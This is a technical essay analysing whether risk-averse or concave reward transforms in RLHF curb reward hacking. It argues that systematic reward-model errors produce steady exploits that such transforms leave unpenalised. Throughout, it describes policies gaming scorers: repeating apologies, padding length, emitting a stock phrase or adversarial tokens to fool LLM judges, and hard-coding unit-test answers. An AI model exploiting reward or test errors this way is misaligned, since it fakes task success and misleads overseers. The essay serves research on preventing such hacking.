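# Risk Aversion over Output Variance and Systematic Reward Hacking

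## Concave rewards, risk aversion and the claim to be tested

Reward hacking happens when a learning system raises its training score by exploiting errors in that score, without a matching gain in true quality, meaning how good its outputs are by the standard its designers intended. In one family of remedies, designers pass the score through a function that flattens towards the top, so each further point counts for less. This makes the training objective risk-averse, meaning that of two systems with the same average score, the one whose scores vary less does better. Whether this protects against reward hacking depends on the kind of error the system exploits.

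Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) commented early on this question in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a survey of ways machine-learning systems could cause accidents. Their running example is a fictional office-cleaning robot. If the designers reward the robot for seeing no mess, it can collect the reward by closing its eyes. One remedy they suggest is capping the reward. They thought a cap could prevent strategies with a small chance of an extreme payoff, but could not stop the robot from closing its eyes.

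For example, suppose that a clean office earns the robot 10 points, and that it can also try a software trick that works one time in a thousand and gives a million points. The trick averages 1,000 points, a hundred times the reward for cleaning. With a ceiling of 10 points, the trick averages 0.01 points, far less than cleaning. The robot can also get 10 points every time by closing its eyes, with or without the ceiling.

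Developers of language models have since tried reward ceilings and gentler reward curves, and some report that these reduce reward hacking. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) presents its curve partly as a defence against hacking, and *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) describes a similar benefit from lower reward ceilings. These results and the remark about the robot can both be right if such changes discourage some kinds of hacking but not others. Which kinds they discourage depends on where the score comes from and how training uses it.

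### How a reward model gets its scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way of fitting language models to human preferences. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide it into three stages. First, developers fine-tune a language model on good demonstrations. In the second stage, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. In one of the survey's examples, an annotator comparing answers to a question about who is president of South Africa preferred one that named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check recent sources over one that named Jacob Zuma. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, often a language model whose final layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single number. In the third stage, they adjust the fine-tuned model, now called the policy, so that its outputs score well with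 the reward model.

The usual bridge between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(x, y) for the score of output y on prompt x. Then

P(y₁ preferred to y₀ on prompt x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

When two answers have equal scores, an annotator has a 50% chance of picking each one. A 2-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 88%, and a 5-point lead raises it to about 99%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

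The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 points to every answer on one prompt and subtracting 3 from every answer on another changes none of the predicted choices. The zero point is therefore arbitrary and can differ between prompts. Wang and colleagues point out that this becomes a practical problem once a developer applies a curve to the score, because a rise from 0 to 1 then changes the result by a different amount than a rise from 100 to 101.

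If annotators' choices are noisy in the way the Bradley–Terry formula assumes, how often they choose one answer over another carries information about how much better it is. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that noisy comparisons reveal cardinal information about the size of differences, while noiseless comparisons reveal only the order. But frequency of choice is a poor measure of importance. Correcting an obvious spelling mistake and correcting dangerous medical advice can both win nearly 100% of comparisons, so Bradley–Terry gives the two improvements the same weight. The example comes from Whitfill and Slocum's *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), which also proves that no training method that uses only "A is better than B" labels can always find the model its developer would most prefer. The problem is worse in real datasets,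 which usually contain only one comparison for each pair of answers.

Whitfill and Slocum then asked annotators how much they would pay for an improvement, across more than 25,000 pairs of responses. A model trained on these amounts predicted them on held-out pairs with 56% less squared error than a model trained on plain choices. Some of that advantage is unsurprising, since the first model was trained and tested on the same kind of label. The payments were also hypothetical. Still, the result suggests that the Bradley–Terry scale does not fully capture the strength of preference that people can report.

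Limited attention also distorts the scale. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models the log-odds of a choice as a default tendency plus the product of the real difference in value and the annotator's attention to it. Even when the default is zero, choices reveal only this product. If attention is the same everywhere, the fitted scores are a stretched or shrunken copy of the real values, with the same proportions. If attention varies, a large difference that is hard to notice can look like a small one.

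Best-of-n draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. It uses only the ranking of the scores, so it returns the same output after any increasing transformation of them. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues for this reason that a reward model for such uses needs only to rank outputs correctly. Training a policy, however, averages the scores, and an average depends on the distances between them.

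### What training maximises

The usual objective is the expected score minus a KL penalty:

maximise E_x [ E_y[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π_ref) ].

E is the average over prompts x and over the outputs y that the policy π produces for each prompt. The KL penalty penalizes the policy for moving its output distribution away from that of the starting model π_ref. For each prompt, it equals the average of log(π(y given x) / π_ref(y given x)) over the policy's outputs, and β sets its weight. Liu, Shi and Sun give the usual reason for the penalty, which is that without it the policy may drift far from the fine-tuned model and exploit weaknesses of the reward model.

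The arbitrary zero point doesn't affect which policy is best under this objective, because adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores raises the value of every policy equally. But the unit matters, because doubling all the scores has the same effect on the best policy as halving β. Training therefore depends on magnitudes that the comparisons fixed only loosely. *GOPO* (2026) describes this as a mismatch between ordinal supervision and cardinal optimisation, and proposes a method that trains on ranks instead.

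Another response is to choose the scale deliberately. Developers can apply an increasing function u, called a per-sample transform, to each output's score before averaging, so that the objective is E[u(r)] instead of E[r]. Because u(r) ranks every pair of answers just as r does, the comparisons cannot rule out the transformed scale, and they give no reason to prefer the raw one.

### Concavity, Jensen's inequality and certainty equivalents

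A concave transform is a per-sample transform whose slope falls as the score rises. For example, raising a score from 1 to 4 increases its square root by one, but increasing the square root by one more requires a score of 9. Economists use concave utility functions to model people who dislike gambles. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, apply the same terms to RLHF, where concave functions express risk aversion, linear functions risk neutrality, and convex functions a taste for risk.

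The mathematical fact underneath is Jensen's inequality. For a concave u and a variable score R,

E[u(R)] ≤ u(E[R]).

In words, the average of the transformed scores never exceeds the transform of the average score. A straight line between two points on a concave curve lies on or below the curve, and the average of two transformed scores lies on that line. If R never varies, the two sides are equal.

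A policy that scores 1 half the time and 9 half the time has an average score of 5. Under the square root, its value is (1 + 3)/2 = 2, the same as that of a policy with a fixed score of 4, since √4 = 2. The certainty equivalent of a spread of scores is the fixed score that has the same value under the objective. Here it is 4, and the one-point gap below the average is the square root's penalty for variation. A steady policy with a score of 4.5 would rank below the variable one on raw scores (4.5 against 5) but above it after the transform (2.12 against 2).

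For small spreads, a standard approximation puts the certainty equivalent at about E[R] − ½ · A · Var(R), where A = −u″/u′ measures how sharply u bends relative to its slope at the average. When u is the square root and the average is 5, A is 0.1. The variance in the example is 16, so the formula gives 4.2, while the exact value is 4.

Risk aversion in this sense is a property of the training objective. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* is instead about AI systems that themselves value each additional unit of resources less than the last and would, for example, take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing.

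### Five risk-averse objectives

The table gives a formula for each of the most relevant objectives, along with its certainty equivalent for an even chance of 1 or 9. R is the variable score, and (z)₊ is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The settings are arbitrary, so the values illustrate how each formula works but don't show which is most cautious.

| Objective | Formula | Setting | Value of an even chance of 1 or 9 | Per-sample transform? |
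|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cap | u(r) = min(r, c) | c = 5 | 3.00 | Yes |
| Exponential utility | u(r) = −e^(−a·r) | a = 0.5 | 2.35 | Yes |
| Centred log-sigmoid | u(r) = log σ(r − r_ref) | r_ref = 5 | 3.12 | Yes |
| Mean-variance | E[R] − λ · Var(R) | λ = 0.1 | 3.40 | No |
| Conditional value at risk | max over η of η − E[(η − R)₊] / α | α = 0.75 | 3.67 | No |

The hard cap, which is the ceiling in the robot example, is a borderline case of a concave transform. Its slope is 1 up to the cap and 0 beyond it, so all scores above the cap count the same.

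*RVPO* (2026) traces its risk-sensitive approach to a 1972 paper by Howard and Matheson on exponential utility in sequential decision problems. The certainty equivalent under exponential utility is −(1/a) · log E[e^(−a·R)], which is closely tied to the entropic risk measure in *Entropic Risk Measure in Policy Search* (2019). Adding a constant to every score shifts this certainty equivalent by the same constant. On a single prompt, the arbitrary zero point therefore does not affect which of two score distributions is preferred, although it can under a square-root utility.

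Wang and colleagues derive the centred log-sigmoid from the probability that an output beats a reference answer. It sets the zero point by subtracting the reference answer's score for the same prompt, r_ref, from the output's score, which cancels any constant that the reward model adds on that prompt. The slope of the curve is close to 1 far below the reference score, exactly one half at that score, and about 0.018 four points above it.

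The mean-variance objective, familiar from Harry Markowitz's 1952 work on choosing investments, subtracts a multiple λ of the variance from the average. It is not a per-sample transform, because variance measures distance from the policy's own average, so each output's contribution depends on everything else the policy produces. The objective can rank a policy above one that never scores lower. With λ = 0.1, a policy that scores 1 or 25 with equal chance has an average of 13 and a variance of 144, which gives −1.4. A policy that scores 1 every time gets 1, and so ranks higher. No increasing per-sample transform can produce that ranking.

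Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. With α = 0.75 and the even chance of 1 or 9, the worst three quarters are all the 1s and half of the 9s, which average 3.67. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, used CVaR to make toxic or negative text rarer, reasoning that in an ordinary average good outputs can make up for rare but severely bad ones. The formula in the table comes from Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, who train a single policy that users can set to different values of α. Both methods count the KL penalty as part of the outcome.

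CVaR is closely related to the hard cap. Since (η − R)₊ equals η − min(R, η), the expression inside the maximum is, for any fixed η, a constant plus E[min(R, η)]/α, which is a rescaled hard cap at η. But the best η is at the edge of the worst fraction α of the policy's own scores, so the cap moves as the policy changes, and Liu, Wu and colleagues train a separate small network to predict it. Because the cap depends on the distribution of the policy's scores, CVaR is not a per-sample transform either.

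### Outputs, prompts and the reward model

"Variation in the score" can refer to different things, and a method that responds to one of them may ignore another.

Output variance is variation across a policy's outputs, with the reward model held fixed. The simplest case is a single prompt that the policy sometimes answers well and sometimes badly. Concave per-sample transforms are sensitive to this variance, as the example with 1 and 9 showed.

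Scores also vary from prompt to prompt. The objective averages over prompts as well as outputs, so an uncentred transform treats both kinds of variation alike. A policy that always scores 9 on half of the prompts and always scores 1 on the rest has an average square root of 2, the same as a policy that scores 9 or 1 with equal probability on every prompt. Some of the variation between prompts may be meaningless because each prompt has its own arbitrary zero, and centring removes that part. Risk measures can also treat prompts and outputs separately. Liu, Wu and colleagues compute CVaR within each prompt and then average, which targets the worst answers to each prompt. Chaudhary and colleagues shrink the training batch as training proceeds, so that the policy concentrates on the prompts with the worst returns.

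Some methods change only the weight given to each prompt. When a program scores answers 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, training can maximise the average over prompts of log p(x), where p(x) is the policy's pass rate on prompt x. *CurveRL* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) discusses this objective among others of its kind. It gives a prompt with a 10% pass rate nine times the weight of one with a 90% pass rate. The logarithm applies to a rate already averaged over outputs, so it is not a per-sample transform. Per-sample transforms can do little with pass-or-fail scores, because any increasing u only rescales and shifts the two possible values, so its curvature has no effect.

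Reward-model uncertainty is doubt about what score an output should get. Developers often estimate it by training several reward models and measuring how much they disagree. Suppose that two reward models both give one answer 5 points, but give another answer 1 and 9. If training applies a concave function to their average, both answers get the same value, because averaging has already removed the disagreement. To penalise the disagreement, a developer must include it in the objective explicitly, as the pessimistic combinations of reward models reviewed in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) do. *RVPO* also needs a separate term for the disagreement it targets, which is between rewards for different goals on the same output.

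Concave per-sample transforms respond to variation in reward across outputs and prompts, not to uncertainty about the reward model. If the reward model gives a bad answer 9 points, the transform uses the 9, even though a careful judge would have given the answer a 2.

### The argument

Here, an exploit is an output, or a way of producing outputs, that scores well above its true quality. An honest strategy is a way of producing outputs that earns its score through true quality. The robot with closed eyes follows a very dependable exploit, but whether exploits of learned reward models are equally dependable is an empirical question. A mathematical objection also remains open, because a concave transform shrinks the lead that a very high score has over a fairly high one, and under a KL penalty, a smaller lead means that training pushes the policy less strongly towards the exploit.

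1. Some errors of a reward model are systematic: they recur in the same direction whenever an output has a certain feature, so that averaging over samples does not remove them.
2. Exploits of systematic errors earn high scores with little variation.
3. A concave objective penalises only variation in the score and low scores.
4. Therefore a concave objective does not penalise these exploits, and it may favour them over honest strategies whose scores vary more.

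## Systematic errors and whether their exploits score reliably

Many studies support premise 1, that reward models make systematic errors. Few studies directly address premise 2, that exploits of these errors score high with little variation. Premise 2 fits some exploits well and others poorly.

### Three kinds of error

An output's score is its true quality plus an error:

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + e(x, y).

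This idealises true quality q as having a known value on the reward model's scale. An error e that is the same for all outputs does no harm, as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. The error becomes harmful when it is larger for some outputs than for others, and how harmful it is depends on whether the policy can learn to produce the overrated ones.

Random noise is error that depends on nothing about the prompt or the output except the output's true quality. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition for verifiers, which are programs or models that score an answer 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. If a verifier randomly passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 20% of right ones, wrong answers average 0.1 and right ones 0.8. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.7, but right answers still score higher on average, so training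 still pushes the model towards them.

Policies can often learn despite very noisy rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes an experiment that flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions. The model still reached 72.02% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.85% without the flips. But another model collapsed when the experimenters flipped only 30%.

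A trained reward model normally gives the same output the same score every time, so strictly speaking its errors are not random. They act like noise when they follow no pattern across outputs.

Rare extreme errors are very large overestimates that the policy encounters only occasionally. One example is the cleaning robot's software trick, which works one time in a thousand, so a batch of 100 attempts has about a 90% chance of containing no successes. The theory of heavy-tailed error is about how such extremes affect training.

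Systematic errors depend on a feature that the policy can learn to produce. If a reward model gives 3 extra points to every answer that contains an apology, the average error is 3 over ten apologetic answers or ten thousand. A rare extreme error can become systematic if the policy learns to trigger it reliably.

### Corrupted reward and the boat race

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) distinguished noisy reward from corrupted reward in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. Most reinforcement-learning methods allow for noise, but a corrupted reward may be a biased estimate of the true reward, so collecting more of it may not correct the error.

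Everitt and colleagues model an agent that moves between states, each with a corruption function that turns the true reward into the reward the agent observes. In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The shower's function turns every true reward into 1, the maximum, while a sound state's function leaves the reward unchanged. An agent that learns about a state's reward only by being in that state never gets evidence against the shower's high reading. They prove that even an agent that treats observed reward merely as evidence about true reward can do almost as badly as possible, because it cannot tell which states are corrupt.

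They also discuss a real case, which OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes first-hand. Its researchers trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course rather than for progress around it. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly hit three targets just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. The agent scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the course.

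The game's score was wrong in the same direction every time the agent circled, which is a clear systematic error. Everitt and colleagues write that the agent "consistently" got a high observed reward while its true reward was always 0. That fits premise 2, but OpenAI published only the average score, so we can't tell from its account how much the agent's score varied or whether human scores varied more.

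### Features that reward models overrate

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) give an example from language in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*. A reward model had learned in training to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy learned to exploit this and kept producing apologies, which earned inflated scores, until training collapsed. This is a single case, but it meets both requirements of premise 1, because the reward model's error depends on a recognisable feature of the answer and the policy can produce that feature in any answer.

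Length is the best-known feature that reward models overrate. According to *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), they often give long answers high scores regardless of how helpful the answers are. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) suggests a likely cause, which is that long answers are over-represented among the preferred answers in comparison data. It also cites a study of rubrics, the lists of criteria that a scorer checks each answer against. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and longer answers tended to satisfy more of them. List formatting and referrals to professionals are other known shortcuts to a high score.

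But reward models do not all err in the same direction. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often five reward models preferred a correct solution to an incorrect one on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. DeBERTa chose correctly 83.7% of the time when the correct solution was verbose, but only 49.5% of the time when it was concise. The other four did better when the correct solution was concise. AllenAI-Llama-8B, for example, chose correctly 81.2% of the time with concise solutions and 56.2% with verbose ones. Padding an answer may therefore raise its score with one reward model and lower it with another. Premise 1 still holds, because a policy usually trains against one fixed reward model, and only that model's errors need to be consistent.

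Language models used as judges make cruder mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that a judge could be made to approve a single colon as an answer. In one training run with a judge susceptible to stock openings, 94.26% of the policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". The phrase has nothing to do with the prompt, so its success cannot depend on whether the policy can solve the problem.

### Why a learned exploit tends to score evenly

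A policy can apologise in reply to almost any prompt, but it can solve only some of the problems it gets, so the honest strategy's score depends on how hard each prompt is. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, add that surface features such as apologies are easier to produce than better reasoning, so training shifts probability towards them.

Hard prompts can also make the scorer less reliable. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that, without a reference answer, rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter. An honest policy scored by such a verifier would get uneven scores even if it solved every problem.

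How much steadier an exploit's score is depends on whether the error replaces the answer's quality in that score or adds to it. Suppose half the prompts are easy, and an honest strategy scores 8 on easy prompts and 2 on hard ones. Its average is 5 and its variance is 9. The table compares two ways a reward model could overrate apologies.

| Strategy | Easy prompts | Hard prompts | Average | Variance |
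|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answers | 8 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Any apology gets 6, whatever else the answer contains | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| An apology adds 3 to the honest score | 11 | 5 | 8 | 9 |

If the apology guarantees the same score whatever else the answer says, the variance disappears, as it does for the robot in the shower. If the apology adds a constant bonus, the average rises and the variance stays the same. Premise 2 therefore describes errors that stop the rest of the answer from affecting the score. A bonus for length or politeness may leave much of the original variation in place.

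Ordinary training also tends to select reliable exploits. Egashira and colleagues trained small language models on decimal arithmetic with a deliberately flawed verifier. One version passed every output containing the word "python". The model learned to write Python-like code and put an arbitrary number where the result should be. Gupta and Joshi report that only 0.6% of its answers were correct at the end of training, compared with 85.6% with a sound verifier. When the trigger word was "Certainly", the model opened its answers with it but still reasoned mostly correctly, and 64.3% of its answers were correct.

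The policy did not adopt a trigger that worked only half of the time, because the trigger offered too small an advantage. If using the trigger means giving up on the problem, a policy that does so passes 50% of the time, while honest arithmetic can pass 85.6% of the time. Pass-or-fail scoring makes it especially hard for an unreliable exploit to win, because no success can score more than 1. Reward-model scores may have no such ceiling. An exploit that scores 20 half of the time and 0 otherwise averages 10, which is better than an honest strategy that always scores 8. Training on the average score can therefore favour an unreliable exploit if it scores high enough when it works.

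### What studies have measured

Testing premise 2 would require measuring both the average and the spread of reward-model scores before and after hacking begins. Such measurements seem to be rare. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, for instance, tracks the reward model's score and the policy's win rate during training, which can show that the score is rising while quality falls, but not whether the spread of scores is shrinking.

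One of the flawed verifiers that Egashira and colleagues used comes close to a direct test of whether exploits score reliably. It passed wrong answers that were close enough to the right one. By about step 50 of training, it was passing almost every wrong answer the policy produced, so almost every output scored 1 and the scores barely varied. True performance then levelled off below what training with a sound verifier achieves. This is good evidence that exploits can score consistently, but the scores were only ever 0 or 1, and the experimenters introduced the error deliberately.

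Huang and colleagues report that learned reward models often give nearly identical scores to different answers to the same prompt, especially late in the policy's training, when the answers have become more alike. But they describe training in general and do not compare policies that exploit the reward model with policies that do not. A better test would compare a policy that had found an exploit with one trained for the same length of time on a corrected reward model, and would report score variation within prompts separately from variation between prompts.

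Uniform scores also make an exploit hard to unlearn. Common training methods compare several outputs for the same prompt and reinforce those that score above the group's average. If all the outputs score the same, none is reinforced over the others. More generally, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows that training slows when the scores of a policy's outputs vary little. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that is consistent with this. A judge marked answers to mathematics problems as pass or fail, and five of ten runs collapsed, mostly onto empty answers that the judge accepted. The policies locked in this behaviour within about 170 steps.

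### Low variance without hacking

Steady scores do not prove that a policy is hacking. Strong optimisation concentrates a policy on a few outputs, and a policy that nearly always gives the same answer to a prompt gets nearly the same score each time, whatever the answer's quality.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show this in a case where the reward contains no error at all. They analyse a single prompt with an excellent output, a mediocre one and some bad ones. In their simulations, these earn 1, 0.8 and −1. The policy chooses outputs with probabilities that depend on an internal score for each, called a logit. In the simplest version of their model, training raises an output's logit at the rate

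π(y) · (r(y) − average reward),

where π(y) is the probability that the policy currently gives the output. An output that the policy rarely produces gains slowly, however good it is.

Suppose the policy starts with a probability of 0.939 on the mediocre output, 0.001 on the excellent one and 0.06 on the bad ones. The average reward is about 0.69. The excellent output's reward is about 0.31 above the average and the mediocre output's is only 0.11 above it, but the mediocre output is 939 times as likely, so its logit rises about 330 times as fast. The policy moves almost all its probability to the mediocre output, and the variance of the reward falls from about 0.18 towards zero. Shang and colleagues prove that escaping this state can take arbitrarily long if the excellent output is rare enough at the start.

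The proof uses exact gradients, a simple policy and a single prompt, so it does not show how often this happens in practice, but it does show that low variance cannot be used to detect reward hacking. It also weakens premise 2, because the honest strategy may become steady too. Early in training, the honest strategy may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next, while an exploit that the policy has already found works on both. Later, the honest strategy may settle on one answer per prompt, which would largely remove its variation within prompts.

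The remaining variation is between prompts, because the policy still cannot solve some problems. A centred transform removes any part of this variation that comes from the arbitrary zero points. The exploit's advantage in scoring steadily is therefore likely to be largest while the policy is still learning to solve the problems honestly.

### Exploits that work only sometimes

Some systematic errors occur on only some prompts. Gupta and Joshi describe a mathematics verifier that accepts answers that are off by one, but only when the reference answer is 10,000 or more. The error is perfectly regular, but a policy can't exploit it on a problem whose answer is 12. Even on problems with large answers, it is hard to exploit because the policy has to get very close to the right answer to benefit. In language tasks, agreeing with the user's opinion can raise the score only when the user has expressed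 one.

A policy can use an exploit where it works and answer honestly elsewhere, which can raise its average score without making the score much steadier. Suppose that an honest policy passes 60% of the time on every type of prompt, and that an exploit always works on a fifth of the prompts. The mixed policy passes 68% of the time, but the variance of its pass-or-fail score falls only from 0.24 to about 0.22.

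Other exploits fail unpredictably, even when similar ones work reliably. Tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process, can be chosen by searching a judge's own output distribution for effective ones. Tokens found this way got judges to pass wrong answers more than 90% of the time in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. More realistic tokens worked between 27.5% and 58% of the time on judges built on Llama models, and at most 23% of the time on those built on Qwen and Gemma models. A pass-or-fail score varies most when the pass rate is 50%, so some of these attacks have close to the highest possible variance. Gupta and Joshi collected these figures, which come from fixed tests rather than from policies trained against the judge. Training would tend to drop the attacks that fail often, unless they earn a high enough reward when they succeed.

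Premise 2 is therefore only a tendency. It is most plausible when the exploited feature suits nearly every prompt and the scorer largely ignores the rest of the answer. It is less plausible for small bonuses, exploits restricted to certain prompts, and rare large rewards. However, the argument needs only a weaker premise, because an exploit gains from an aversion to variation whenever its score varies less than the honest alternative's. For example, an exploit with an average score of 6 and a variance of 4 meets that condition against an honest strategy with the same average and a variance of 9.

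## Why a concave transform does not penalise a reliable exploit

According to premise 3, a concave objective penalises an exploit only if its scores vary or are low. Part of this claim follows from the order of the scores alone.

### Single outputs keep their order

Suppose a reward model gives an exploit 9 points, an honest answer 7 and a poor answer 3. The square roots of these scores are 3, 2.65 and 1.73. The gaps are smaller, but the exploit still comes first. Any strictly increasing function u preserves this order, because r(x, y₁) > r(x, y₂) holds exactly when u(r(x, y₁)) > u(r(x, y₂)).

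Best-of-n with a single reward model therefore picks the same output with or without the transform. *Whether or Where?* (2026) calculates the average quality of that output from the ranking of the scores alone. If exploits fill the top 5% of the ranking, best-of-16 picks one about 56% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁶), and no strictly increasing transform changes that. Wang and colleagues got better results from best-of-n after transforming the scores, with n as high as 191. But they ranked outputs by the sum of a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score, and transforming scores before adding them can change the order.

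A hard cap is not strictly increasing, so it can create ties, but it cannot put the honest answer ahead of the exploit. A cap at 8 leaves the exploit ahead, 8 to 7. A cap at 6 gives both answers 6, so best-of-n with random tie-breaking picks the honest answer half the time. That is an improvement, but the cap also erases any real differences in quality above 6.

Rounding has a similar effect. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) stored scores in bfloat16, a compact 16-bit number format, and found that on average only 6–40% of the scores in a prompt's pool of outputs were distinct. A concave transform that levels off can create more ties. For example, u(r) = 1 − e^(−r) turns scores of 8 and 9 into 0.99966 and 0.99988, and bfloat16 rounds both to 1.

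When training uses a single prompt and no KL penalty, a strictly increasing transform of the score does not change the best policy. An average of transformed scores cannot exceed the highest of them, so the best policy always gives the output with the highest score. If that output is the exploit, the policy scores 9 every time, and there is no variance for risk aversion to penalise.

A concave transform cannot rule out a reliable exploit, but it may delay how soon training reaches it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves a lower bound on the time that training needs to raise the average score by a given amount. The bound is proportional to the variance of the reward at the start of training to the power −1/3, so it grows as the variance shrinks. If a policy begins by splitting its outputs evenly between an honest answer that scores 7 and an exploit that scores 9, a centred log-sigmoid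 with a reference score of 3 turns those scores into −0.018 and −0.002. The gap falls from 2 to about 0.016, which reduces the variance about 16,000-fold and raises the lower bound about 25-fold.

### Pass-or-fail scores

When a unit test or an answer checker gives only 0 or 1, concavity has no effect at all. Any increasing u agrees on these two values with a straight line:

u(r) = u(0) + (u(1) − u(0)) · r.

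If a policy passes with probability p, its average transformed score is u(0) + (u(1) − u(0)) · p, which rises with p for any increasing u, concave or not. Suppose an honest strategy passes 85.6% of the time and an exploit always passes. If u turns a fail into 2 and a pass into 7, the honest strategy averages 6.28 and the exploit averages 7. The variance of the pass/fail score is p(1 − p), so two strategies that pass equally often have equally variable scores.

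A coding model can write a program that recognises the inputs in the unit tests and prints the expected answers. This program gets a reward of 1, the same as a program that solves the problem. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the general difficulty that every distribution over passing outputs earns the same maximum reward, including one that always produces the same output. The reward therefore gives REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, no basis for favouring one passing output over another. A developer has to improve the tests to remove the exploit.

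Training methods sometimes apply a curve to the pass rate instead of to each score. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that several popular methods maximise an increasing function h of the pass rate p, averaged over questions. The slope of h determines how much a small gain in a question's pass rate counts. The table gives this slope at three pass rates. The second and third rows are idealisations that assume many samples per question.

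| Method | h(p) | Slope at p = 10% | At 50% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling, which trains only on passing outputs | log p | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |
| GRPO, which normalises scores within a group | 2 · arcsin(√p) | 3.3 | 2 | 3.3 |

These methods distribute effort differently across questions. On a single question, as Davis and Recht point out, they all pose the same problem, because every increasing transform h(p) is highest when the pass probability p is highest. A policy flexible enough to pass every question every time maximises all of their objectives, and a pass is any answer the checker accepts, including an exploit.

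*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the logarithm's slope combines the slopes of pass@1, pass@2, pass@3 and so on, where pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. An exploit that passes the checker raises each of these chances as much as a real solution would.

### Normalising scores within a group

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) draws several outputs for the same prompt and trains on each one's normalised score:

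(Rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε),

where Rᵢ is the output's score and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If one output in a group of four passes, it gets 1.73 and the others get −0.58. Replacing 0 and 1 with 2 and 7 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by five (ignoring ε), so the normalised scores stay the same. Whatever rescaling an increasing transform applies to pass-or-fail scores, this step cancels it.

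The same thing happens with a reward model whenever a group contains only two different scores. One exploit at 9 and three honest answers at 7 also get 1.73 and −0.58. Applying the centred log-sigmoid first, with a reference score of 3, does not change these values, provided that ε is much smaller than the new standard deviation of about 0.007. The transform shrinks the gap between 7 and 9 more than a hundredfold, but normalisation reverses this. Combining the two may therefore remove much of the delay that the transform would otherwise cause.

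Curvature matters again when a group contains three or more different scores. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that a reward for code can count how many tests the program passes, or include terms for style and brevity. Suppose three programs pass 0, 5 and 10 tests. Their normalised scores are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Taking square roots of the raw scores first changes these to −1.36, 0.33 and 1.03, so training now also reinforces the program that passes 5 tests. But a program that special-cases all ten tests still gets the highest score.

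### Comparing whole strategies

A real policy uses the same parameters for every prompt and cannot always produce the highest-scoring output, so training also has to compare strategies whose scores vary. Let X be the score of an exploit and Y the score of an honest strategy, each varying over prompts and outputs. Let c be the lowest score the exploit ever gets. If c is at least the honest strategy's average, then for every increasing concave u,

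E[u(X)] ≥ u(c) ≥ u(E[Y]) ≥ E[u(Y)].

The first inequality holds because the exploit never scores below c. The second holds because u is increasing, and the third is Jensen's inequality. For example, suppose the exploit scores 6 or 7 with equal chance, while the honest strategy scores 2 or 8 with equal chance and averages 5. If u is the square root, the four quantities are 2.55, 2.45, 2.24 and 2.12. The proof holds however sharply u bends, so a developer cannot fix the problem by choosing a more concave u. If the transform is centred, the same argument applies to the centred scores.

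The condition on c is stricter than necessary. Suppose the honest strategy scores 2 or 8 with equal chance, and the exploit scores 3 or 7 with equal chance. The exploit sometimes scores below the honest average of 5, but every concave u still ranks it at least as high as the honest strategy. We can show this by adding noise to the exploit's scores. Turn each 3 into a 2 with probability 5/6 and into an 8 otherwise, and turn each 7 into an 8 with probability 5/6 and into a 2 otherwise. The noise averages zero at both starting scores, and the result is the honest distribution. By Jensen's inequality, adding such noise cannot raise the average of a concave function.

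Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, made this idea the basis of a general definition. They proved that, for two gambles with the same average, the following statements are equivalent:

- Every risk-averse person likes the second gamble no better than the first.
- The second gamble has the same distribution as the first plus noise that averages zero whatever the first gamble pays.
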